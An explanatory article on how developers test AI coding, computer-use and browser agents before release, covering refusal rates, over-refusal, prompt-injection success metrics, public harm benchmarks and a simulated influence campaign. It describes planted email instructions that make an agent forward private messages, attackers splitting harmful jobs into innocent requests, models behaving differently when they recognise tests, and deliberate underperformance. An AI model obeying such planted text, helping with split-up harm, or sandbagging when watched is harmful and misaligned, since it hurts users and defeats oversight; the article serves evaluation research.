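# Pre-deployment evaluation of malicious use and prompt injection in AI coding, computer-use and browser agents

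## What is tested before release, and why agents need tests of their own

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing an AI developer does before it releases a model. For a chatbot, much of that testing checks whether the model answers dangerous questions or wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models can now also edit code, run commands, click through websites and send messages, so developers test whether a model will carry out harmful work for a user who asks for it, and whether an outsider can take it over by planting instructions in something it reads. Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

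### One errand, step by step

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser, or a mouse and keyboard. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a user's inbox to summarise the unread email. The harness also holds the developer's standing instructions and the permissions that determine what the agent may do without asking first.

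In rough outline, the harness starts the errand by giving the model the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a call to a tool that lists unread messages. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests the messages one at a time, and the harness adds the text of each to the input, until the model has enough to write a summary. Unless the harness stops for approval, the user sees none of this until the end. By then the model's input contains text from the developer, the user and everyone who sent an email that week.

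An agent's surface is the kind of environment it works in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers four surfaces: coding, tool use, computer use through a graphical screen, and browser use. The same task can appear on several surfaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, describes two tests that gave the model email. In one, the messages came from a simulated mail server through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside data. In the other, the model used a virtual machine and had to navigate by clicking and typing, as a person would.

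Results from chat tests don't carry over to agents. A person reads a chat reply before anything happens, whereas an agent may have sent a message before anyone reviews it. A harmful job can also consist of steps that each look routine. There is also practical evidence for testing agents separately. In September 2025, Anthropic described its single-message chat tests as becoming saturated, meaning that the model passed nearly all of them, while the coding-agent tests in the same system card still showed clear differences between models.

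### Who the attacker is

In malicious use, the attacker is the user. For example, someone who has obtained a colleague's password might ask the agent to go through the colleague's mailbox and collect whatever looks private. Nobody has tampered with the agent, and it understands the instructions, but it should refuse to follow them.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding an instruction in content that the agent will read. Anthropic's example also uses an inbox. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can both read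 private data and act on the user's behalf is exposed.

Refusing the whole task would be a poor outcome in the second case, because the user asked for something innocent. A good agent ignores the planted instruction and finishes the summary. A test that counts only successful attacks does not measure whether the agent finished it.

The two threats also call for different kinds of judgement, so a model can handle one well and the other badly. A model has to recognise that a request is harmful to refuse a malicious user, but to resist an injection it has to keep track of where an instruction came from, because the instruction itself may look routine, such as a request to forward an email.

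Two of Anthropic's recent models show that models that refuse harmful tasks about equally often can differ widely in their resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic (2026) reported in its online summaries of model tests that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of harmful computer-use tasks, against 79.5% for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. That gap is only three or four tasks out of 112, too small to call Haiku the safer model against malicious users. On a benchmark of injection attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 7.1% chance of succeeding against Haiku and a 1.0% chance against Opus. Most of Haiku's remaining weakness to injection was in computer use through a screen.

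### Counting refusals and counting break-ins

The basic measure for malicious use is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so developers also measure over-refusal, which is declining permitted requests. The hard cases are dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. The standard example is testing a website for weaknesses, which both security staff and attackers do. Refusal and over-refusal can rise together. On cyber-related coding tests in June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

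Injection tests need other measures, because attackers can try again. The attempt-level success rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. The scenario-level success rate is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In an invented example, testers make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 80 of the 8,000 attempts succeed. The attempt-level rate is 1%, but the scenario-level rate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if all the successes fall in one scenario, to 100%, if two fall in each.

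A third measure, success within k attempts, is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with the same probability p, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the invented example, if the successes are spread evenly, p is 1% in every scenario and the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If all the successes are in one scenario, p is 40% there and zero elsewhere, and the average chance across the 40 scenarios is about 2.5%. Real attempts are seldom independent, especially when the attacker learns from failures, so the formula can illustrate how the measure behaves but can't replace testing with repeated attempts.

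Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one email to a thousand strangers cares about the attempt-level rate, while someone who can spend a month trying to get one company's payroll cares whether any attempt will ever work.

### Which version of the model

Each of these scores applies to a particular version of a model in a particular setting. Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as classifiers (programs that sort text or actions into allowed and not allowed) that inspect inputs or block actions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. The safeguards against prompt injection include probes that check what a tool returns before the model acts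 on it. Some classifiers trigger a fallback, in which an earlier model answers instead.

Developers make a helpful-only model by removing or reducing its training to refuse harmful requests. They use it to measure capability, because when a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. When a system card gives a result "without safeguards", it usually means an ordinary model rather than a helpful-only one, with its training to refuse intact and only the outer protections removed.

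Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on many snapshots, some helpful-only and some with full safety training. Different snapshots were strong in different areas. To judge catastrophic risk, Anthropic counted a score if any snapshot had reached it, which is the cautious choice when the concern is what a model could do.

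Agentic safety tests, by contrast, are mostly run on the final model, because they concern how the released model will behave and an early snapshot may behave quite differently. Anthropic ran all its agentic safety tests for Sonnet 4.5 on the final production snapshot, and it again used the final snapshot for Fable 5.1. Testing this late presumably leaves little time to retrain a model that does badly, though developers can run similar tests earlier as well.

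Agentic safety is one of seven areas of pre-release testing in the Fable 5.1 card, and two of the others are easily confused with it. Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a known chemical weapon or exploit a software flaw. The alignment assessment checks whether the model lies, cheats on its training tasks or tries to get out of its test environment when nobody has told it to. An agent that forwards the inbox to a stranger because an email contained instructions to do so has failed an injection test, which is part of agentic safety, whereas the alignment assessment would cover an agent that did this unprompted.

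These categories overlap. Anthropic also scores cooperation with misuse in its alignment assessment, and its agentic safety chapter includes a simulated influence campaign that is a capability test and uses a helpful-only model. The company runs most of these evaluations itself and engages outside testers under a framework that also covers its duties under Californian and European rules.

### From a naming in 2022 to a chapter in 2026

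The flaw behind prompt injection was known before it had that name. The security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, followed instructions contained in text it had been given to translate. A day later, Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

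Simon Willison took the term "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a programmer inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor can type a command instead of a name and the database will execute it. The well-known fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how the models were built. Much of the later testing exists because agent developers have no equivalent fix and must instead measure how often attacks succeed.

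In those first examples, the attacker was the person typing. This is direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override instructions that rank above their own, such as those of the company that built the translation app. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which content from another source passes for the user's instruction. Wikipedia treats their paper as the start of this second class. Willison (2024) complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break its own safety rules. Jailbreaking is a tool for malicious users, so it belongs with the first threat, malicious use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, also separates misuse from injection.

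The contents pages of Anthropic's system cards roughly show how agent testing grew after that. Claude Code, listed in the later contents pages, is Anthropic's coding agent. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Models and date of card | Length of agentic safety chapter | Headings on malicious use | Headings on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 3 pages | Computer use; agentic coding | Computer use |
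| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 pages | Agentic coding; Claude Code | Outside benchmark; Model Context Protocol; computer use; tool use |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 13 pages | Claude Code; computer use; influence campaigns | External red teaming; coding; computer use; browser use |

The cards also got longer, from a little over 120 pages to about 210, but the chapter on agents grew faster. Some of its growth comes from splitting up results that used to be combined. The single injection section of May 2025 has "computer use" in its heading, but the around 600 scenarios Anthropic used also covered coding platforms, web browsers and email. Anthropic reported them as one score per model, with and without safeguards. Later cards give each surface its own result, which matters a good deal if a model resists injection well in a terminal but poorly when it operates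 a screen. The influence campaigns have no counterpart among the 2025 headings. The growth was also uneven. Malicious computer use has a section in May 2025, none that September, and one again in 2026.

The list of tests had more or less settled by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 covers malicious coding and computer use, influence operations and prompt injection, and the company ran largely the same tests on Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a walkthrough of the card for Fable 5.2, which followed in November, lists agentic safety under chapter 5, with influence campaigns at 5.1.3 and prompt injection at 5.2, the same places as in September.

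## Fixed sets of harmful tasks: does the agent refuse?

In the simplest test for malicious use, testers write a list of tasks that no agent should carry out, give the model each task along with working tools, and count how many it refuses. Developers try to keep the list fixed between releases so they can compare a new model's score with the previous model's.

### What is on the lists

Anthropic described two such lists in its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. One, for Claude Code, has 61 prompts that break the company's usage policy, including requests for malware, for code that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic, and for software that monitors a person without consent. Another 61 prompts are sensitive but permitted, such as scanning a network, testing a website for weaknesses, or interpreting the results of a penetration test (a break-in attempt that the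 system's owner has agreed to). The model has the standard Claude Code tools. Anthropic runs each prompt ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs, because the model can refuse a request on one run and accept it on the next.

The test uses Claude Code's standing instructions. The classifiers that might block a request in the finished product are turned off, so one score applies to both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

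The permitted prompts measure over-refusal. They come from the same narrow field as the prohibited prompts and share their vocabulary, so a model has to work out the purpose of each request. The two groups aren't matched prompt for prompt, though. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed 49 prohibited prompts and 61 permitted ones.

The other list has 112 harmful tasks for a computer-use agent. The model works in a sandbox, a test computer sealed off from real systems, and can use either the graphical screen or typed commands. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, making and spreading harmful content, and "scaled abuse", meaning misuse that depends on volume. When it discussed Opus 4.6's results, Anthropic mentioned tasks such as automatically liking videos and posting fake customer testimonials across review sites.

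This list includes no permitted tasks, so the test can't show whether a model also refuses harmless requests, such as filling in an ordinary web form because it asks for a home address.

Anthropic also doesn't define a refusal in its description of either test. That matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can complete part of a task before stopping. Chat responses can also be hard to classify. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user asked Mythos 5.1 several times, in different words, for a roster of supporters with made-up identities. The model declined each time, but while declining it described how someone could create one.

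### The scores

These are the results Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Model | Prohibited coding prompts refused | Permitted coding prompts assisted | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.71% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse prohibited coding prompts in about 59 of 610 runs, and Opus 5 in about 100. On the permitted prompts, Mythos 5.1 failed about ten times and Opus 5 twice.

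Opus 5 ranked last at refusing malicious coding and first at refusing malicious computer use. Training that makes a model refuse malware requests evidently doesn't determine how it handles a request to compile a dossier on someone's neighbour. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5's gains over Claude Opus 4.8 on computer use came mostly from tasks like this, which target private individuals, and from requests for fraudulent documents.

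Opus 4.8 had refused 81.70% of the same tasks, down from 89.29% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic said this was because the model tended to begin work without examining what a task might be for. It was more likely to treat requests to collect public data as straightforward technical jobs. That sounds like a side effect of training a model to get on with tasks, though Anthropic didn't say so.

The next Opus model, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, moved the same way. Of the models Anthropic compared, it helped with permitted coding requests most often and refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic's October summaries put its coding refusal rate at 81.0%. The computer-use scores for successive releases from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 were roughly 88, 88, 89, 82, 94 and 80%. The models became far better at most other things over the same releases, so these results show no sign that refusal improves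 with general ability.

### The same model, a different score

Some of that movement comes from the tests. Anthropic reruns its older models for each new system card, and the same model's score changes from one card to the next. The table below gives the share of prohibited Claude Code prompts that each model refused, followed by the share of permitted prompts it assisted with.

| Model | Earlier publication | Later publication |
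|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.08% / 92.12% (its own card) | 89.42% / 99.82% (July 2026) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% / 99.82% (July 2026) | 83.6% / 99.7% (September 2026) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% / 91.55% (July 2026) | 90.7% / 96.9% (September 2026) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% / 99.64% (July 2026) | 90.7% / 99.0% (September 2026) |

Anthropic attributes the differences to "evaluation updates" but doesn't list them. Opus 4.8's strictness score fell by almost six points and its helpfulness score rose by almost eight between two documents, although nobody had retrained the model. A looser grader or a rewritten set of prompts could explain the change.

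The updates also didn't affect all models equally. On prohibited prompts, Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 by 1.25 points in July and by about seven in September. Opus 5 therefore looks clearly laxer with malicious programmers in the later table, but roughly tied with Mythos 5 in the earlier one.

Mythos 5.1 fell from 90.3% in its own card to 88.5% in Anthropic's October summaries. The biggest change is in computer use, where the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 77.68% in the Opus 4.6 card and 58.9% in October. Mythos 5.1 rose on computer use, from 85.71% to 87.5%. It is therefore much safer to compare scores within one publication than across two, and the long Opus series above should be treated as approximate.

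### How far 90.3% could be off

Suppose the test never changed. The score would still carry some uncertainty, and the amount depends on what counts as one observation.

The usual margin of error for a percentage, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of independent observations. For Mythos 5.1, p is 0.903. If all 610 malicious runs were independent, the margin would be 2.3 percentage points either way.

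However, ten runs of the same prompt are hardly independent. If the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, nine of the ten runs add no information, and the test has only 61 independent observations. The margin of error is then 7.4 points either way, for a range of about 83% to 98%.

The truth is presumably between the two. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is ρ, the 610 runs are worth 610/(1 + 9ρ) independent observations. With a ρ of 0.5, they would be worth about 111, and the margin would be 5.5 points.

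The right margin also depends on the question. Run-to-run variation, at most 2.3 points, is enough to judge whether Mythos 5.1 would score about 90% again on the same 61 prompts. Estimating its score on malicious coding requests in general requires the wider margin, and even that assumes the prompts are a random sample of such requests, which they aren't, because Anthropic's staff chose them.

An average refusal rate of 90.3% can also come from very different behaviour. One model might always refuse 55 of the prompts and always carry out the other six, so a user would gain nothing by asking again. Another might refuse every prompt about nine times in ten. Ten tries at any one prompt would then have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.903^10) of at least one success, if the tries were independent. Anthropic's table gives only the average, so we can't tell which of these Mythos 5.1 resembles.

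Comparing two models is also difficult. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 6.7 points on the prohibited prompts. If only the prompts count toward the sample size, and if each model had faced a different set of 61, the margin of error for the difference would be about 12 points.

Both models faced the same prompts, which makes them easier to compare because any prompt that both refuse can be ignored. Suppose, for illustration, that each model is perfectly consistent and they disagree on just four prompts, all of which Mythos 5.1 refuses. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so this would be weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is stricter. If Opus 5 were instead a little laxer on thirty different prompts, the same 6.7-point gap would be convincing. Anthropic published neither a paired comparison nor margins of error with these figures, although the same card gives margins of error for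 many of the chat results.

Opus 5 refused 105 of the 112 computer-use tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 96. If these are treated as separate samples, the difference is 8.0 percentage points, barely more than the margin of error of 7.9. The test conditions also differed slightly. Anthropic averaged Opus 5's results with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, but tested the Mythos models only with thinking.

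### Refusing more and helping less

In the September table, Mythos 5.1 is a little stricter than Opus 5, but the effect of that difference depends on how many requests are malicious. If 100 of 10,000 security requests were malicious, then at the September rates Mythos 5.1 would refuse about 160 legitimate requests and comply with about 10 malicious ones. Opus 5 would refuse about 30 legitimate requests and comply with about 16 malicious ones. Whether stopping six more malicious requests justifies refusing 130 more legitimate ones depends on how harmful the malicious requests are, which refusal rates don't measure.

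Sonnet 5 is the clearest case of strictness making a model less helpful. In July, it had the highest refusal rate of the four models in Anthropic's table but also the lowest assistance rate, at 91.55%, while the other three were all above 99%.

But the rest of the evidence doesn't show a simple trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with permitted ones. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic ran the Claude Code test once without extra instructions and once with the Claude Code instructions, plus a reminder after every file the models read to consider whether it was malicious. With these additions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate rose from 63.06% to 95.10%, and its rate of assistance with permitted requests rose from 96.56% to 98.20%. Both rates rose for all four models tested, so a few sentences of context made the models better at telling harmful requests from permitted ones.

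Training can have the same effect. In Anthropic's October figures, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of prohibited prompts, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and assisted with 98.9% of permitted ones, up from 88.7%. There is presumably still a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones in the hardest cases, where the words are the same and only the user's purpose differs. In other cases, refusing too much and refusing too little may both come from being bad at telling prohibited requests from permitted ones.

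By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had concluded that the file reminder no longer gave any model in Claude Code a measurable security benefit, and had removed it. Older scores "with mitigations" therefore come from a different setup than those in later cards.

In the finished product, classifiers separate from the model also block some requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and it acknowledged that they would still block some harmless requests. They trigger by mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more readily than Opus 5's. The 98.4% assistance rate doesn't account for these blocks, so a security tester using Fable 5.1 should expect more refusals than the table suggests.

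### The test that disappeared

Anthropic's cards up to Opus 4.6 also included a test called "agentic coding". It consisted of 150 malicious coding requests, which the company had used since the first Claude 4 models. The model had coding tools but no additional safeguards. Opus 4.6 refused all but one request, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused all 150, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7%.

The Opus 4.8 card does not include the test, and Anthropic gave no reason in the chapter where it used to appear. The most likely reason is in the Opus 4.6 card, where Anthropic wrote that the test could still reveal a sudden regression but had "otherwise become saturated". Every model passes a saturated test, so running it takes effort but no longer helps to choose between models.

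Its last results still help in judging the remaining tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7% of the agentic coding requests and, without extra instructions, 63.06% of the prohibited Claude Code prompts. In both tests the model was writing code with tools, and the requests violated the same usage policy, so the difference must come largely from the prompts, and perhaps from the tools. The refusal rate a developer reports for malicious requests therefore depends about as much on the list of requests as on the model.

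Dropping a saturated test leaves outsiders unable to check that newer models still pass it. This matters because refusal rates on the harder tests have been falling as well as rising.

### Public benchmarks

Researchers outside the large developers have built sets of harmful tasks that anyone can inspect. The best-known sets date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are for models that developers have since replaced, but their designs address some of the problems above.

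The review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) covers thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts. It identifies RMCBench as the first built to measure whether models resist such requests, whereas earlier coding tests measured only skill. The eleven models in the original RMCBench study refused 28.71% of the time overall, and 40.36% of the time when the request was a plain description of the malicious program.

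Those models only wrote code, but a later benchmark, RedCode, has agents run it. The agent works in a sealed container, and scripts check what its code did, so a tester can tell a refusal from a failed attempt. One part of RedCode asks for malware from eight families, and the scoring relies on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products.

RedCode tested 19 models in three harnesses. The agents were more likely to refuse dangerous operations on the operating system than to refuse buggy code. They also refused requests less often when these were written in ordinary language rather than in code. More capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more effective malware, so each failure to refuse becomes more harmful as models improve.

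AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2025), covers more than coding, with 110 malicious tasks in areas such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The agent uses simulated tools, so it sends no real messages. Each task has its own checklist. Programs score most items, and a language model judges those that need interpretation. Because the checklist gives partial credit, AgentHarm can distinguish an agent that refused from one that tried and did the job badly, which a refusal rate alone can't do. Its main finding was that leading models of the time often complied without any jailbreak.

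Like Anthropic, SafeArena (Tur et al., 2025) pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones. It tests web agents on 250 of each across four imitation websites. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks. That figure depends on skill as well as willingness, because an agent that tried a harmful task but could not navigate the website would look as safe as one that refused.

OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) has 150 tasks set on an ordinary desktop, covering deliberate misuse, prompt injection and mistakes the agent makes unprompted. A language model reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent behaved safely. It agreed with human reviewers fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That much disagreement is tolerable when agents fail often, as they did then, but it would obscure a difference of a few points between two models that both refuse about 90% of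 harmful tasks.

A program that checks the outcome avoids that noise, but it can catch only what its developer thought to check for. The review found no statistic on rater agreement for RedCode, which makes sense because scripts score that benchmark.

### Does refusal carry over from chat?

The usual argument for testing agents separately is that developers mostly use conversations to train models to refuse, and that models refuse less reliably once they have tools. Testing this properly requires giving the same model the same requests in conversation and with tools.

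*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks. Models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots attempted them as browser agents. After people reworded the instructions, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one built on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

That is good evidence about 2024 models, but it shouldn't be extended to 2026 models. Sonnet 4.5 refused 148 of Anthropic's 150 harmful agentic coding requests when it had tools and no external safeguards, so access to tools doesn't by itself stop a model from refusing. Mythos 5.1 refused 299 of 300 harmful election requests in chat and 85.71% of harmful computer-use tasks. This difference isn't clear evidence that the earlier gap between chat and agentic refusals persists, because the two tests used different prompts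 on different subjects, and the computer-use tasks may be harder to recognise as harmful.

The claim probably holds only in a narrower form. Recent models refuse blatant requests both as chatbots and as agents. They are worse at refusing harmful tasks that resemble ordinary work, and agents get far more of those than chatbots do. This fits Anthropic's account of Opus 4.8, which started collecting data without asking what it was for. Testing current models on the same tasks in both settings would settle the matter and would be inexpensive.

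### Harm in innocent pieces

Every prompt in these sets has to contain enough evidence of harm to justify a refusal, but a real attacker can leave that evidence out. For example, someone can compile a file on a private person with some searches and a spreadsheet. If they never mention the purpose, each request is one that honest customers make every day. The hackers behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 split their work into innocent-looking requests like these. A model could score 100% on the Claude Code test and still help them, because each test item is a single request.

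One way developers respond is to test whole conversations. In Anthropic's election tests, a simulated user keeps pressing over several messages. Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% of those conversations (±5 points), compared with 99.67% of single harmful requests, which suggests that longer exchanges are harder to handle. However, these are chat tests, and they mostly measure how the model handles a persistent user, while a user who splits up a job well doesn't need to persist.

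Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which an AI model reviews many simulated sessions and scores how readily the tested model cooperated with misuse. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. In September, it found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. The Claude Code test, which uses single coding prompts, ranked the two models in the opposite order. The audit seems closer to how a patient attacker would behave, so the Claude Code test alone is weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is the safer agent.

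Another approach is to rely less on judging intent. Fable's classifiers block some risky kinds of security work regardless of who is asking, and Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks for organisations it has vetted. This avoids the problem of harmful requests being worded innocently, but it also turns away honest users who haven't applied for vetting. It does little about surveillance or bulk abuse, because the individual steps don't fall within a restricted field. If an attacker spreads the steps across several accounts or several companies' models, no single conversation contains the whole pattern.

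Testers could also score what the agent did to the system it worked on, whatever the user had asked for. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) does this for coding agents given harmless requests. Programs check whether the agent finished the task and, separately, whether it caused harm. Frontier agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing harm. A refusal test would not detect these failures because the agents had no reason to refuse the requests.

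## Simulated operations: what could the model do if it did not refuse?

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses malicious requests, but not how much harm it does when it complies. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and its successor refuses 95%, so the successor accepts half as many. If each request it accepts leads to three times as much harm, the total harm still rises by half. Developers therefore measure a model's capability for harm separately, using a helpful-only model.

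Testing a helpful-only model shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past every refusal by jailbreaking the model, disguising the task, or stealing the model and retraining it. This probably overstates what many attackers could do, since someone who has to disguise each step will usually get less out of a model. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators model versions with safety training, without it, or both.

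### A campaign on imitation platforms

One test in Anthropic's agentic safety chapter uses a helpful-only model to simulate a covert influence campaign on social media. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the test, traces it to the system card Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic updated the method for Opus 5 in July and used the updated version for Mythos 5.1 in September.

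The harness connects the model to a mock-up of several social media platforms, with tools for creating and acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking results. The model has to run a several-week campaign. The environment bans accounts and limits how fast they can act, much as real platforms do, so the model has to recover from setbacks as well as write posts. Claude models play the campaign's targets.

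One scenario is a campaign to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate, and the other is a campaign to inflame divisions within a country. Each has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of fake personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each level, or 48 runs per model, and scores each run on a 32-point rubric. It reports the median score of the eight runs at the highest difficulty level.

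| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Later in September, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only Opus 5.5 did better on this test than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Refusal rates have risen and fallen between releases, but these scores have broadly followed the models' general ability.

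Mythos 5.1's median score over eight runs of the voter suppression scenario was 29.5 out of 32. The median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth scores, so the lower of those two must be at least 27. At least five runs therefore scored 27 or more, but the other three could have failed completely without changing the median. An operator who could start several campaigns and keep whichever ones worked would care most about the best runs. The failure rate would matter more to someone with a single chance. Anthropic published neither the best scores nor the failure rate.

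We can't interpret the half-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on voter suppression without the spread of scores. Mythos 5.1's lead over Mythos 5 is harder to attribute to chance, since it is at least five points in both scenarios. Anthropic's description of the test in the September card doesn't list what earns points or include a score for experienced human operators, so we can't tell whether 29.5 is better or worse than a professional team would score.

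### Two tiers and an inconclusive result

Anthropic interprets the scores using two tiers of harmful manipulation from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its legal duties on AI risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps of an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive operations from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, it must also form relationships and exploit trust on its own, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

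In July, Anthropic judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". In September, it placed the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 within the range it associates with Tier 2, but classified the tier as "inconclusive" because the test appeared to be saturated, with the model at or near the highest measurable score, and because the targets were simulated. Tier 2 depends partly on whether a real person comes to trust the model and whether a change of belief lasts, and neither can be measured with a Claude model playing a voter.

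The updated test saturated quickly. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, which included the test, on 24 July and the Mythos 5.1 card on 1 September, less than six weeks later. Mythos 5.1 gained 5.5 points over Mythos 5 on voter suppression and 5.0 on polarisation, which left only 2.5 and 3.5 points to gain. If the next model improved by as much again, the test couldn't register the full gain. Opus 5.5's "slightly less capable" result has a similar problem, because two models near the top of a scale can look closer than they are.

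Other capability tests had saturated before this one. The first part of Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, notes that Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's tests of cyber risk and that the company considered this acceptable.

Saturation is a bigger problem in these capability tests than in refusal tests. If every model refuses every request on a list, the result is still reassuring about that list. But once a helpful-only model can do everything a capability test requires, the developer can no longer measure how much more it can do, and this tends to happen just as models become dangerous enough for that measurement to matter.

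### Can such a test support a release?

The stronger of the two reasons for "inconclusive" is that the targets were simulated, because this leaves part of the Tier 2 definition untested. A score near the ceiling suggests that a model's true ability is at least that high, so saturation isn't a reason to think that Mythos 5.1 falls short of Tier 2. At most, it shows that the test no longer separates models near the threshold.

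*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), an outside article on influence operations, supports that argument. It accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The simulation mostly measures how competently a model runs a campaign, which is separate from whether the campaign changes anyone's mind. Anthropic drew the same distinction when it concluded that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 has "operational capability" but that its effectiveness against real people is unproven.

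However, if Tier 2 requires effects on real people and the test has no such effects, any score would have been inconclusive, even a perfect 32. The obvious objection is that a test that can't produce a clear positive result can't support a decision to release a model.

A defender of the test could reply that it works as a screen. A model that can't sustain a campaign on imitation platforms is unlikely to sustain one on real platforms, so a low score is informative even though a high score isn't. On this view, Anthropic could reasonably use the test to clear Opus 5, but a model that scored high would need a better test.

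I find this convincing for low scores, with one condition, which is that the model has to be trying.

A model that recognised the platforms as fake might behave differently on them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit sessions with Mythos 5.2, up from 35% with Mythos 5.1, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Those audits differed in kind from the influence simulation, so the percentages don't carry over, but the same doubt applies to any reassuringly low score.

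Developers can check for deliberate underperformance. According to the second part of Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from that model's dangerous capability tests, including some from a helpful-only snapshot, and had another model grade them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness.

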